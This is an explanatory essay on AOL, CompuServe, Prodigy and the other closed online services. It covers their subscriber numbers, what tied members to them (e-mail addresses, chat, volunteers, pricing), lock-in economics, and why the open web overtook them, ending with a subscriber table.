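# AOL, the Open Internet and Whether Precautionary Rules Would Have Preserved a Dominant Platform

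## What were AOL and the other closed online services?

America Online, or AOL, was one of several American companies that sold home computer users access to a private network in the 1980s and early 1990s. Subscribers dialled into the company's computers by telephone to get mail, news, games and shopping, and to talk to other subscribers. Its largest rivals were CompuServe and Prodigy. All three were closed online services because each company ran its own network, supplied the software and chose the content, and outsiders needed its permission to offer anything there. The internet developed alongside them with no company in charge, and overtook them within a few years.

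For a while, though, most Americans who went online at home did so through these services. Their combined membership was under 1 million in 1989, according to Savetz's *Five facts about the growing demographics of the online world*. By June 1995 they had nearly 12 million subscribers, compared with 2 million people who connected to the internet directly, according to the Times Mirror Center's report on a national poll, *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations* (1995).

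### An evening online in 1993

A subscriber needed a personal computer, a telephone line and a modem, which turns a computer's data into sounds a phone line can carry. Eng, Schwartz and Baig (1993) estimated in *America Online is hooked up for growth* that 11 million PCs had a modem and that only a third of those used an online service. The software was usually free. Coates (1994) reported in *Get Used to Those Busy Signals as the Electronic Frontier Fills Up* that manufacturers sold 6 million PCs to American homes in 1993, and that nearly all had a built-in modem and most came with a sign-up offer for at least one service.

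The program dialled a local number, and nobody else in the house could use that line until the session ended. AOL rented capacity on public data networks such as Sprint's, which received the call at a bank of modems in a nearby city and carried the data to AOL's host computers, where the service ran. Prodigy had built its own network, with mainframes in White Plains, New York, and minicomputers in 214 cities and towns.

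In early 1994, AOL was so crowded between about nine and midnight that its president, Steve Case, had the software turn callers away once the system was full. Case would not disclose the limit, but outside technicians guessed it was about 10,000 simultaneous users. According to Coates, callers usually got through after four or five attempts.

A 2,400-bit-per-second modem moved roughly 240 characters a second, so a full screen of text took around eight seconds to arrive and a photograph took minutes. Faster connections came city by city. *AOL in December, 1994* (Slivka, 2017) reprints a letter in which Case told members they could now connect at 9,600 bits per second in about 200 cities and at 14,400 in about 100.

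The subscriber then saw the company's own menu. AOL members typed a "keyword" such as PERSONAL FINANCE to jump to a section, and CompuServe members typed "go" and a name. According to Case's letter, AOL's keywords in late 1994 led to material such as business pages from the *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and the *San Jose Mercury News* and mutual fund data from Morningstar. *Business Week*, which Case advertised as exclusive to AOL, was coming soon. Publishers needed a deal with a service to appear on it, and they chose different services. Poynter, a journalism institute, has published a list of 1994 launches in which the *New York Times* went to AOL, the *Detroit Free Press* to CompuServe and the Atlanta papers to Prodigy. A household that wanted both the New York and Detroit papers online therefore needed two accounts.

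Much of the appeal of these services was talking with other people. A 1994 magazine article by Douglas Gomery, excerpted in Afflictor's *Some Futurists See The Germ Of The 21st Century*, mentioned discussion boards on hockey teams, office etiquette, opera and nuclear proliferation. CompuServe opened a live chat system in 1980, and its forums had paid managers who earned more when their forums did well. AOL built much of its business on chat rooms, where members typed to one another in real time under invented names. Prodigy was slow to add either feature.

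The companies policed their services. Kathleen Flinn described AOL staff who watched the chat rooms, deleted what they objected to and cancelled the accounts of persistent offenders. Her account was a sidebar to Simson Garfinkel's January 1996 survey of the industry for the magazine *Internet Underground*. Critics alleged that AOL also kept a secret list of forbidden words.

IO's *Internet 101*, a price guide from May 1995, lists AOL at $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour. An hour every night would have cost about $84 a month. Few people did that. A trade survey from the start of 1995 found that households typically spent $20 to $30 a month, which at AOL's rates buys roughly eight to twelve hours. Prodigy began with a flat fee. It lost 5% of its customers after raising its prices in July 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On-Line Computer Services Reach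 3.9 Million Homes*, published that September.

The services had somewhat different users. The Times Mirror Center (1995) reported that 51% of AOL's users usually went online in the evening, compared with 29% of all online users, and that half of AOL's users went online wholly or mostly for pleasure. CompuServe's users leaned more towards work.

### The companies

CompuServe, the oldest, began in Columbus, Ohio, in 1969 as a time-sharing firm, renting out hours on its large computers to businesses that could not afford their own. In 1979 it started selling the idle evening hours to hobbyists, and the tax-preparation company H&R Block bought it the following year.

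Prodigy had the richest backers. CBS, IBM and the retailer Sears set it up in 1984. After CBS left, IBM and Sears opened the service in a few cities in 1988 and nationally in 1990. It was aimed at families, had pictures where CompuServe had text, and carried advertising from the start. General Electric opened GEnie in October 1985. Like CompuServe, it was a way to sell computer time that business customers left unused at night.

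AOL grew out of Control Video Corporation, founded in 1983, which sold a service that sent games by telephone to Atari consoles. The company was close to bankruptcy almost immediately, and in 1985 some of its staff formed Quantum Computer Services, which launched a network for owners of Commodore home computers. Quantum then launched similar services with the electronics retailer Tandy and with Apple. It named its service America Online in 1989 and gave the company the same name in 1991, the year Steve Case became chief executive.

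Two much larger firms entered the market late. In June 1994, Apple opened eWorld, a service for its Macintosh computers that used software licensed from AOL. Microsoft launched the Microsoft Network, or MSN, on the same day as Windows 95 in August 1995, and put it on the new operating system's desktop.

Membership figures from the period need some care. In the table below, the 1993 column comes from Eng and colleagues. The January 1995 column comes from a trade newsletter's survey, as given in the Los Angeles Times' *On-Line Computer Services Had Another Boom Year, Survey Says* (1995). The last column comes from Garfinkel, except for eWorld's figure, which dates from September.

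| Service | Owner | Open to home users | June 1993 | January 1995 | December 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prodigy | IBM and Sears | 1988 | 2 million | 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
| CompuServe | H&R Block | 1979 | 1.3 million | 2.45 million | 2.2 million |
| GEnie | General Electric | 1985 | 400,000 | no figure | no figure |
| AOL | public shareholders | 1985 | 285,000 | over 1.5 million | 4 million |
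| eWorld | Apple | 1994 | not yet open | no figure | 115,000 |
| MSN | Microsoft | 1995 | not yet open | not yet open | no figure |

Prodigy reported 2 million users by counting every family member with a login, while a newsletter that counted households found only 950,000 in September 1993. Prodigy's apparent loss of 800,000 people in eighteen months came from this difference in counting. The ranking of the leading services in any given month therefore depends partly on whose count is used.

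In 1993 AOL was the smallest of the four services that Eng and colleagues listed, with about 7% of their combined members. It grew by 59% in one six-month stretch of that year, but *This sounds absolutely fabulous* (Barry, 1996) gives figures from the analysts Odyssey that still placed it third in July 1994. At the start of 1995 AOL had roughly a quarter of all subscribers, and CompuServe had nearly 40%. AOL passed both rivals only that summer, when it had more than 3 million members, according to a *Wired* article quoted in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. Even then CompuServe had larger sales, $583 million against $394 million in each company's latest financial year.

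The Times Mirror Center found that 18% of subscribers had signed up with more than one online service, a practice economists call multi-homing.

### How the internet differed

*EFF/ACLU v. Reno CDA Challenge Decision* (1996), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, opens its findings with one of the plainest descriptions of the early internet. The American Civil Liberties Union and others had sued that year to stop the Communications Decency Act, a law against indecent material online. Before arguing about the law, they and the government agreed on the description of how the network worked, which makes it about as neutral as a source from that time gets.

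The judges described the internet as a "network of networks". Governments, universities, charities and companies each owned some of the machines, and no single body administered the whole. It worked because hundreds of thousands of separate operators had each chosen to use the same protocols, which are rules for how computers exchange data. The World Wide Web, then the fastest-growing part of the internet, worked the same way. An organisation could join it by connecting a computer, which could cost less than $1,500, to the internet and running the right software. No one could block a site from a central point.

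On a closed service, the subscriber's computer exchanged data only with the company's host computers. CompuServe's members, for example, ran CompuServe Information Manager, which used the company's private protocol. They could reach only what CompuServe had stored on its own machines or built a link to. An internet user's computer, by contrast, could exchange data with any other machine on the network, and its owner could choose any program that followed the public protocols.

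The closed services and the internet differed in whether a newcomer needed permission to join or publish. Users connected to both with a modem and a local call, and CompuServe's own network even moved data in small packets, as the internet does.

CompuServe told Garfinkel that it planned to replace its private protocol with the one that internet users dialled in with. A subscriber's PC would then itself be on the internet and could run any internet program. The change would consist mostly of new programs on CompuServe's central computers. Prodigy's members could view web pages through the service from 1994, but they could not use software that needed its own internet connection.

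An internet service provider (ISP) sold only the connection. It gave customers a number to dial and a link to the open internet, and it did not choose the content there. ISPs ranged from local start-ups to national firms. The Internet Access Company started in Massachusetts in 1994 with financing from a handful of credit cards and had about 14,500 customers when Garfinkel called.

Closed services could connect to the outside through gateways, which are links that let a service's users exchange mail or data with people who aren't on it. CompuServe had one for internet mail in 1989, and GEnie opened its own in July 1993. By December 1994 AOL's gateways covered mail, file transfer and more than 14,000 public discussion groups, and Case was promising to add the web that winter. Each company still decided which outside services to connect and when.

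A walled garden is a service whose owner decides what users can reach and who may offer things to them. AOL was one in 1993, and so was any mobile phone company that chose which programs its customers' handsets could run.

The closed services and the internet are hard to compare by size. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recorded that fewer than 300 computers were on the internet in 1981, fewer than 90,000 in 1989, over a million in 1993 and more than 9.4 million by 1996. It put internet users at up to 40 million worldwide and subscribers to the American online services at almost 12 million, but those groups overlap because the services also offered internet access by then. Survey results for 1995 differ widely. The Times Mirror Center reported 12 million subscribers and 2 million direct internet users, while a poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1995)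 reported 3.9 million subscribers and 5.8 million Americans with direct access. The two polls probably classified people differently, especially those who went online at work. The court's subscriber figure matches the Times Mirror Center's, which is some reason to prefer that poll for home use.

### The question about early rules

A precautionary rule restricts a technology, or demands proof of safety or identity, before anyone has shown harm. Suppose that in 1993 Congress had required anyone opening a computer network to the public to first prove to a federal agency that children would be safe on it. AOL could at least have submitted evidence, since it had staff watching its chat rooms and a billing record for every account, but the internet had no owner who could do so. Some people conclude that cautious early rules would have kept closed services as the normal way to go online and left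 the open internet to universities and laboratories. They usually name AOL as the company that would have stayed dominant, although it was in fourth place in the summer of 1993. Whether they are right depends on why customers stayed with these services, why they left, and how the rules that governments did write affected large and small networks.

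## What kept customers on AOL?

AOL charged by the month, so members could leave whenever they liked, and large numbers did. Some who stayed liked AOL best. Others might have preferred a rival but had friends on AOL, or an e-mail address they did not want to give up. Economists call the first tie a network effect, which exists when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The second is a switching cost, which is what a user loses in money, effort, contacts or data by moving to a rival. Lock-in occurs when the two together keep people on a service they would otherwise leave. How much lock-in AOL had matters because a company with strong lock-in can outlast a better competitor.

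### Addresses, chat rooms and volunteers

A member's screen name doubled as an e-mail address ending in "@aol.com". Mail to that address went to AOL's computers, and members who moved to another company could not take the address with them. They had to tell everyone their new address and risked missing someone. Greenman reported in *Is There Life After AOL?* (2001) that Dusty Donaldson, who worked for a law firm in North Carolina, put up with AOL's advertisements for seven years partly because people knew her address.

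AOL made its e-mail free in 2006, so customers no longer needed a paid subscription to keep their addresses. In 2014, 2.3 million people were still paying for AOL's dial-up connection, and Fortune (2014) reported that some of them wrongly thought they would lose their e-mail if they switched to broadband.

Chat probably mattered more. Rose reported in *Keyword* (1996), a *Wired* feature on AOL, that 86% of members used e-mail, but that chat took up a quarter of the 40 million hours they spent online each month. Brian Henley ran a golf site that drew about as many visitors on the internet as on AOL. He told Rose that some of the AOL visitors came every night, and that many of them went straight to the chat room. They could easily have found golf scores elsewhere, but not the people they chatted with.

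Members did much of the work of running AOL's online communities. *America Online volunteers* (Postigo, 2009) draws on US Department of Labor interviews to describe 14,000 volunteers who hosted chat rooms, monitored message boards and, until about 1996, built some of AOL's own pages. Prospective chat hosts took four online classes and an exam, then worked alongside an experienced host for at least two months. Hosts worked at least two two-hour shifts a week. They greeted people, kept the conversation going and could silence anyone who broke the rules.

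For each hour of this work, AOL credited a volunteer with two free hours online. At $2.95 an hour, a host who worked four hours a week earned about $100 worth of access a month and would lose it by leaving. In December 1996 AOL moved to a flat price of $19.95 a month, which capped the value of the credit at that amount, and some volunteers began to think of themselves as unpaid staff. One of them told the Labor Department that before 1996 volunteers had created or maintained 90% of what members saw. That volunteer had a stake in the dispute, but AOL clearly got a lot of its quality for very little money. It shut the programme down by 2005 and later paid $15 million to settle a lawsuit over it, according to Smith's *The Dial-Up Volunteer Army* (2021).

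By 1996 members also had the Buddy List, which showed which of their friends were online. A potter in New Mexico told Greenman that AOL's pop-up advertisements drove her crazy, but that she had stayed for three years because she and her friends were used to the Buddy List.

### Content and billing

AOL paid its content partners 10 to 20% of revenues, depending on how long members spent in each partner's area, plus a bounty for every subscriber a partner brought in, according to the business-school case study *America Online Inc* (Stohr, Viswanathan and White, 1999). Publishers could still leave for a better offer, as *Time* magazine did in 1995 when CompuServe guaranteed it $3.5 million and AOL only $1 million. AOL then tried to grow its own brands through a programme called the Greenhouse, which gave start-ups up to $500,000 and promised to promote them. In return, AOL typically took a 20%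 stake and the rights to their programming for two or three years.

Content alone probably kept few customers on AOL. Rose found that by late 1996 most of AOL's brands were just as easy to get on the web. The Motley Fool, an investment guide that began on AOL, also had a website, yet two-thirds of its 40,000 daily visitors still came through AOL. Steve Case attributed this mostly to the community that had grown up there.

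Exclusive areas also divided users, which made the closed services' network effects a nuisance for publishers with readers on several services. The theatre magazine *Playbill* ran forums on several services, and its readers on AOL could not talk to its readers on Prodigy. In 1997 it closed its AOL channel and opened a website with forums for anyone with a browser, according to The Nation's *America Online*.

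Some members stayed through inattention. AOL charged their credit cards automatically each month, and Fortune reported that some of AOL's remaining dial-up customers in 2014 had forgotten to cancel. The Los Angeles Times column *Questioning AOL’s Numbers and Clinton’s Effect on the Market* cited the experience of trying to cancel as an example of why so many users were dissatisfied.

AOL's hourly pricing, however, meant that the customers with the strongest ties to its chat rooms also had the most to save by leaving. Rose estimated that a third of AOL's customers had historically generated two-thirds of its revenue, helped by chat enthusiasts with bills of over $100 a month. Until July 1996, a customer who spent 40 hours a month online paid AOL $113.20, while ISPs were selling unlimited time for $19.95. To keep that customer, AOL had to be worth $93 a month more than an ISP.

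According to America Online's *Form 10-K* (1996), its annual report to investors, the company scheduled online events to keep members interested and had set up "loyalty labs" to test new ways of persuading them to stay.

### Discs and the Windows desktop

AOL's best-known marketing attracted customers but did little to keep them. Jan Brandt, the head of marketing, had free discs sent to as many households as possible, and to some of them several times. AOL also put discs in cereal boxes and supermarkets. Each disc came with some free hours, and The History of the Web notes that people collected discs for years to get more hours.

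People used under 2% of mass-mailed CD-ROMs as intended, according to the federal court's findings in the antitrust case against Microsoft, posted by the U.S. Department of Justice (2006). The judge concluded that such mailings were profitable only for online subscription services, because each new customer kept paying for months or years.

According to a reply from Case in SiliconANGLE's *How Much Did AOL Spend on All Those CDs?* (2010), the average subscriber in the early 1990s stayed about 25 months and brought in about $350, and AOL aimed to spend a tenth of that, or $35, to win one. By the spring of 1996 it was spending $50 to $55 per new subscriber, according to Befumo's *AOL's 4Q Analysis* (1996) on The Motley Fool. At $50 per subscriber, AOL could spend about $1 per disc if 2 discs in 100 produced a subscriber.

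Computer makers were the other main channel. In January 1996 Microsoft bought PCs from five manufacturers and found AOL's software preinstalled on them, displayed more prominently than Microsoft's own service, MSN. According to the same court findings in *United States v. Microsoft*, AOL's deals with the manufacturers were short-term and depended on Microsoft's tolerance, so Case wanted a guaranteed place on the Windows desktop. Microsoft agreed in March 1996 to put an AOL icon in a desktop folder. In return, AOL promised to make Microsoft's Internet Explorer its standard browser and to keep other browsers to at most 15% of the copies it shipped.

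Nearly three years later AOL bought Netscape, the maker of the rival browser, but kept its deal with Microsoft. AOL executives told the board that the folder was a valued source of new customers. Even at the height of its success, AOL was making concessions for access to another company's platform.

Desktop placement did not determine which service had more customers. By mid-1996, MSN had about 800,000 customers despite having its own icon directly on the desktop, while AOL had 6.2 million.

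### When a user stays and when a user leaves

A simple model puts these forces together. Take the value of each service to one user in dollars a month, after paying its price. A user stays with AOL if:

AOL's quality + network value of AOL ≥ rival's quality + network value of the rival − switching cost

Network value is what a user gains from being able to reach other people. Suppose it is $0.50 a month for every million users, and that AOL's own quality is worth $10 a month and the rival's $14. AOL has 10 million users and the rival has 2 million. The switching cost is $3 a month, which could be a one-time inconvenience valued at $72 and spread over two years.

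| | Stay with AOL | Move to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 10 + 5 = 15 | 14 + 1 − 3 = 12 |
| Gateway between the two | 10 + 6 = 16 | 14 + 6 − 3 = 17 |

Without a gateway, the user stays on AOL, the worse service. AOL's larger network is worth $4 more and switching costs $3, which together exceed the rival's $4 lead in quality. With a gateway, users of either service can reach all 12 million people. AOL's members gain $1 each and the rival's members gain $5 each, which eliminates AOL's $4 network advantage. The user then switches, because the rival's $4 quality lead exceeds the $3 switching cost.

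Gateways weaken lock-in by letting every company's customers benefit from the size of one company's network, but they do not reduce the switching cost. A former member could still write to friends on AOL, since AOL exchanged mail with the internet, but could not keep the old address. AOL had no such gateway for its chat rooms, and its instant messages went only to people who used AOL's own software. The first row of the table is therefore more accurate for chat and the second for e-mail.

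### What economists have argued about lock-in

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled firms that sell competing networks to buyers who must guess how large each will become. More than one guess can prove right, because if buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even where it would benefit society as a whole, while small firms tend to want it. The table shows the same conflict, since the gateway raises the user's best option from $15 to $17 but AOL loses a customer.

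In the first row, a user who moves alone gets $12, less than the $15 from staying, but if all of AOL's members moved together, each would get 14 + 6 − 3, or $17. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, studied when a group gets stuck like this by looking at firms that decide one after another whether to adopt a new standard. If all the firms prefer the new standard and know that the others do too, the first one moves, confident that the rest will follow. If they are unsure of one another's preferences, firms that mildly favour the new standard wait to see what the others do, and the move may never begin. They called this excess inertia. AOL's millions of members were strangers with no way to arrange to leave together, as a group of six friends could have done.

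*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how chance could settle which technology wins. New users arrive in random order, half preferring technology A and half preferring B, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If the preference is worth $2 a month and each million users adds $0.50 a month to a technology's value, then once A leads by more than 4 million users, every new user chooses A, including those who prefer B. An early run of luck can therefore lock in either technology, even the one that would have been worse in the long run.

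The closed services did not develop as Arthur's model predicts. In the model, new customers choose the bigger network even though they have no switching costs. But AOL was the smallest of the leading services in 1993 and had overtaken the others by the summer of 1995. A great many new customers chose the smaller network, which suggests that size attracted them much less than AOL's easy software, chat rooms and free discs did.

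In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explained that firms expecting to lock customers in compete hard to win them with free trials and low opening prices, then earn the money back later. AOL's free-trial discs fit this pattern well. They accepted that this early competition can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but thought that it more often favours established firms and makes entry harder. They also thought that firms choose incompatibility too often.

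Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that harmful lock-in is common. The standard example was the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly survived even though August Dvorak had designed a better layout. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they traced the evidence for Dvorak's layout to a wartime Navy study in which Dvorak may have been involved, and cited a 1956 government test that found no advantage in retraining typists. Their general argument is that if a rival product's advantage exceeds the cost of switching, someone can profit by helping people switch. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they added that a choice that turns out badly is not a market failure if nobody could have known better at the time.

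Defenders of the theory, including the economic historian Paul David, who had made the keyboard example famous, replied that this sets the bar too high. A losing product never gets the investment that would show how good it could have become, so proven cases will be scarce even if lock-in is common. Another difficulty is that nobody can collect the profit from moving people to a better network unless somebody owns that network, and nobody owned the internet.

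In AOL's case, many companies sold internet connections and could profit by winning AOL's customers. In 2001 Microsoft spent $50 million on a campaign to attract them, offering three free months and a price fixed until 2003. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument therefore fits AOL's internet connection fairly well. It fits the Buddy List less well, because a discount could not bring a member's friends along.

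### How strong AOL's hold was

AOL kept its established members much better than its newer ones, who made up most of its membership in the mid-1990s. Case's figure of a 25-month stay implies that about 4% of subscribers left each month in the early 1990s. In the quarter that ended in June 1996, by Rose's account, 2.1 million people signed up, AOL rejected 300,000 of them and 1.4 million members left. AOL had about 6 million members, so it was losing roughly 8% a month. It gained only 400,000 members that quarter, at a cost of $210 to $240 each.

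Befumo worked backwards from AOL's marketing budget to a lower count of about 1.6 million joiners, but still found that AOL added four subscribers for every one it kept. Both counts include people who quit after trying the free hours and some who used stolen credit cards, so they overstate how many established members were leaving.

In its accounts, AOL in effect assumed that its members would stay. It recorded the cost of winning subscribers as an asset, to be written down over 12 months and later over 24. American accounting rules allowed this only with persuasive evidence that the customers would keep paying. The SEC, the stock-market regulator, found in *In the Matter of America Online, Inc* (2000) that AOL had no such evidence. Most members had joined within the past year, and retention fell throughout the year to June 1996 as unlimited-use rivals appeared. By the end of that year the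 asset was $314 million, or 61% of shareholders' equity. Had AOL counted the costs as it incurred them, its pretax profit of $62 million for the year would have been a loss of $175 million. AOL settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Many members also had more than one online account. Stohr and colleagues reported an estimate of 15 to 20% of AOL's subscribers in early 1997, close to the Times Mirror Center's figure of 18% for all the services. Citing a press release, they also reported that 45% of AT&T's internet customers had come from AOL. AOL was struggling at the time because its new flat price had jammed its phone lines.

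Multi-homing weakens lock-in because a rival can win customers without first persuading them to give up AOL. It also let AOL keep some revenue from customers who had switched to a rival for their connection. A dog breeder in California told Greenman in 2001 that she had moved to a cable connection but kept her AOL account for $9.95 a month because dropping it altogether was painful.

The evidence that AOL had a firmer hold on its customers comes from after 1997. AOL raised its price from $19.95 to $21.95 in 1998, and by 2001 it had more than twice as many subscribers. According to a press clipping on Columbia University's *AOL* page, just over 3% of members left each month, or more than 8 million a year. Those figures imply about 22 million members, which dates the clipping to around 2000. Greenman gave 2 to 5% as normal for internet providers, so AOL was keeping its members about as well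 as its competitors were.

Price and membership figures don't show whether customers stayed because they liked AOL or because they felt stuck there. Former users' reasons for leaving are more informative. In a December 2000 survey of 646 former users, 46% cited trouble getting through by phone and 45% cited lower prices elsewhere. Ordinary faults and savings were enough to make these people leave, however much they valued their AOL address and their friends there.

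By the summer of 2003 AOL had lost 1.2 million subscribers in a year, mostly to high-speed connections and cheaper dial-up, according to Internet News' *AOL Might Have Puffed Up Sub Figures*. It still counted roughly 25 million subscribers, but 4 million of them were on trials.

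## Why did the open internet overtake the closed services?

The closed services stopped being closed between about 1994 and 1998, and AOL's membership grew more than tenfold in those years. AOL still had 25 million subscribers in 2003, ten years after the web became free for anyone to use. This doesn't fit the usual account, in which AOL's customers left for the open internet when it arrived. AOL's decline began only at the end of 2002, mainly because of broadband.

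### The web becomes free to use

Tim Berners-Lee invented the web in 1989 at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, so that physicists in different institutes could share information. On 30 April 1993 CERN put three pieces of web software in the public domain: a simple browser, a simple server and a library of code for other programmers to build on. Anyone could now run or rewrite the software without asking or paying. By late 1993 CERN knew of over 500 web servers, and the web made up 1% of internet traffic.

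People already had other ways to find things on the internet. Gopher, written at the University of Minnesota, arranged documents in menus, and WAIS searched collections of text. In a piece for the twentieth anniversary of the release, CERN credited the web's success to its simplicity and its free software. Gopher's history is some evidence that price mattered. Minnesota announced in early 1993 that it would charge some organisations for its server software, and programmers became wary of building on it.

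The early web was mostly text. In 1993 programmers at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that showed pictures and text on the same page and let readers follow links with a mouse. Several of them helped start Netscape, which released its Navigator browser in late 1994.

Home users also needed a connection, and an ISP could sell them one without hiring editors or signing up publishers, so even a small company could start an ISP. In October 1996 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,003 people who went online. Nearly 20% subscribed to an ISP, up from under 10% sixteen months earlier, and the share who had ever used the web had risen from 21% to 73%.

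### Publishing without a contract

Each publisher's deal with AOL took staff time and usually money. To publish on the web, a newspaper needed only a server or rented space on someone else's. In 1995 some publishers were still choosing closed services while others chose the internet. On Poynter's list for that year, the *Richmond Times-Dispatch* went to Prodigy, while the *Boston Globe*, the *Arizona Republic* and the new magazine *Salon* went straight to the internet.

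Matthew Gray, a student at MIT, wrote a program that counted 130 websites in June 1993 and about 10,000 in December 1994. He estimated 230,000 for June 1996. No company could have bought content on that scale. AOL's entire revenue in the year to June 1996 was $1.09 billion, enough to fund about 2,200 start-ups at the Greenhouse programme's top rate of $500,000 each.

Most of those 230,000 sites interested almost nobody. But AOL's editors had to guess in advance what members would want, and they could guess wrong. On the web, someone with an odd idea for a site could put it up without an editor's approval, and if people liked it, others copied it.

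### Why AOL let the internet in

AOL opened to the internet in stages. It already had gateways for mail and discussion groups when it bought the browser maker BookLink in November 1994. During 1995 it built web access into its own software.

AOL also started selling internet access separately. In June 1995 it announced that it was paying $11 million, mostly in its own shares, for GNN, a web publication that anyone with a browser could read (America Online, 1995). That October it relaunched GNN as an internet access service that cost $14.95 a month for 20 hours, just over a quarter of the $54.20 it charged for the same 20 hours on AOL.

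A made-up example shows why a company might do this. Suppose a household values AOL's chat rooms and easy software at $8 a month and its exclusive content at $6. It values the web at $2 while there is little on it, and at $20 once there is a lot.

| | Value of AOL | Value of an ISP | AOL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small web, no gateway | 8 + 6 = 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Large web, no gateway | 8 + 6 = 14 | 20 | −6 |
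| Large web, gateway | 8 + 6 + 20 = 34 | 20 | 14 |
| Large web, gateway, AOL's publishers also on the web | 8 + 26 = 34 | 26 | 8 |

AOL's lead is the most it can charge above an ISP's price before the household leaves. AOL loses the household once the web is large enough, unless it offers a gateway, which lets it keep the household and even charge more for a time.

Each gateway to the internet helped AOL keep subscribers but weakened the case for a closed service. Once members could browse the web, a newspaper could reach them through its own site and keep all the advertising revenue. Publishers therefore had less reason to give AOL anything exclusive, and AOL's lead shrank to the value of its software and its community.

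The closed services also gave the web much of its early audience. The Pew Research Center found that 44% of web users in October 1996 reached it through a commercial online service, compared with 28% who dialled in through an ISP. According to cuttings collected by Columbia University, the web accounted for only 11% of the time AOL's members spent on the service early in 1996, although half of their e-mail was already internet mail.

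### The flat price and the end of the rivals

AOL next dropped its hourly charges because it was losing members to ISPs with unlimited plans. After it matched them with a flat price in December 1996, average use rose from 7 to 23 hours a month, and AOL didn't have enough modems. According to another Columbia University page, a testing firm hired by AT&T, which ran a competing ISP, found in January 1997 that evening callers got through to AOL 36.7% of the time and to AT&T 93.4% of the time. AT&T had an interest in that result, but AOL's members were also complaining that they couldn't get through.

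Membership kept rising anyway, reaching 12 million in the spring of 1998, with about 5 million of them joining since the flat price began, according to InternetNews' *AOL Claims 12 Million Mark*. AOL no longer earned more when members stayed online longer, so it looked to advertisers and shops for income. That income grew by 47% in a single quarter in 1997 and was about $80 million, or 17% of revenue, according to *America Online Reports Record Year-End Results* (Fischer, 1997).

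The other closed services did worse than AOL. Pew found that between June 1995 and October 1996 CompuServe's share of online users fell from 14% to 7% and Prodigy's from 15% to 6%, while AOL's rose from 20% to 29%. These shares exaggerate the losses because the online population was growing quickly. As a share of all American adults, CompuServe's users fell only from about 2% to 1.5%, while AOL's more than doubled, from about 2.8% to 6.4%.

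Apple closed eWorld in March 1996. IBM and Sears sold Prodigy the same year, and its new owners turned it into an ISP.

Microsoft changed course fastest. It had designed MSN as a closed service, but three months before the launch Bill Gates told his executives in a memo that the internet now mattered more than anything else they were working on. Microsoft released a web-based MSN in December 1996 and shut down the original in 1998. The move broke up the old service's message boards and chat rooms, as members had warned it would.

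In February 1998, AOL traded ANS, a subsidiary that had built the internet backbone run for the National Science Foundation, the US science funding agency, to the telephone company WorldCom. In return, AOL received CompuServe's online service, valued at $280 million, plus $147 million in cash, according to America Online's *Form 10-Q* (1999). AOL gave up its own part of the internet's infrastructure and gained about 2 million customers. In March 1999 it completed its purchase of Netscape, a deal valued at $4.2 billion when announced.

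Few people who followed the industry had expected this. Rose later recalled that *Wired* had thought AOL too uncool to write about because it was an online service, not the internet. In February 1996 the research firm Forrester predicted that online services' combined subscribers would peak at 15.8 million in 1998 and fall to 12.5 million by 2000. AOL alone had 22.2 million in March 2000. Forrester was right that publishers would move to the web, but it assumed that subscribers would have to leave AOL to follow them.

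### Was AOL ever on the internet?

Engineers were still arguing about this in 2025. That August, Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's core protocols, asked Steve Case how AOL came to adopt the internet and posted the answer to a mailing list on internet history. Case wrote that AOL had to build everything itself in 1985 because it was illegal for the company to connect to the internet, and that it spent the next decade working towards doing so. He attributed AOL's growth in the late 1990s to being the easiest, cheapest and fastest way for consumers to get online.

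Parts of this account are doubtful. CompuServe had a gateway for internet mail in 1989, so the ban on commercial traffic was looser than Case remembered. AOL was no cheaper than most ISPs, and in early 1997 many of its callers could not connect. The claim that AOL was "easiest" has the best support.

Sullivan (2025), in *AOL in perspective*, a reply on the same list, questioned whether AOL had been connected to the internet in the usual sense. To Sullivan, who had worked on the 2001 launch of .info, a new family of internet addresses, AOL looked like a gateway system with the internet "over there". The internet's address directory lists the location of each website, and each entry has an expiry time. AOL kept some entries after they had expired, so its members could be sent to a website's old location after it had moved. The operators of .info had promised that changes would show up within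 24 hours, and AOL was so large that this promise became hard to keep.

MacFie (2025) argues in *AOL in perspective* that AOL wanted to be a portal like Yahoo and MSN, a starting page that gathers news, search and mail in one place, and never wanted to be an ISP.

Sullivan's example is better evidence that AOL's internet connection worked badly than that it was missing. It does show that members still reached the network through AOL's machines in 2001. For publishers, though, the important change had come in 1995, when websites could reach AOL's members without AOL's consent.

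### How many subscribers AOL had

The table's figures up to 1996 come from America Online's annual report to the SEC. The later ones come from press reports of the company's announcements: Fischer for 1997, Tech Monitor for 1999, Streaming Media's *America Online Releases Third Quarter Earnings Report* for 2000 and the Los Angeles Times' *America Online Tops 32 Million Subscribers* for 2001. The source for 2002 is InternetNews' *Ted Leaves, But AOL’s Woes Remain*, for 2006 World Screen's *Time Warner Delivers Q4, Full-Year Gains*, and for 2009 Next TV's *Time Warner to Spin Off AOL This Year* (2009).

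| Date | Worldwide | United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 1992 | 182,000 | |
| June 1993 | 303,000 | |
| June 1994 | 903,000 | |
| June 1995 | 3.0 million | |
| June 1996 | 6.2 million | |
| June 1997 | 8.6 million | |
| March 1999 | 16.9 million | |
| March 2000 | 22.2 million | |
| November 2001 | 32 million | |
| December 2002 | 35.2 million | 26.5 million |
| December 2006 | | 13.2 million |
| March 2009 | | 6.3 million |

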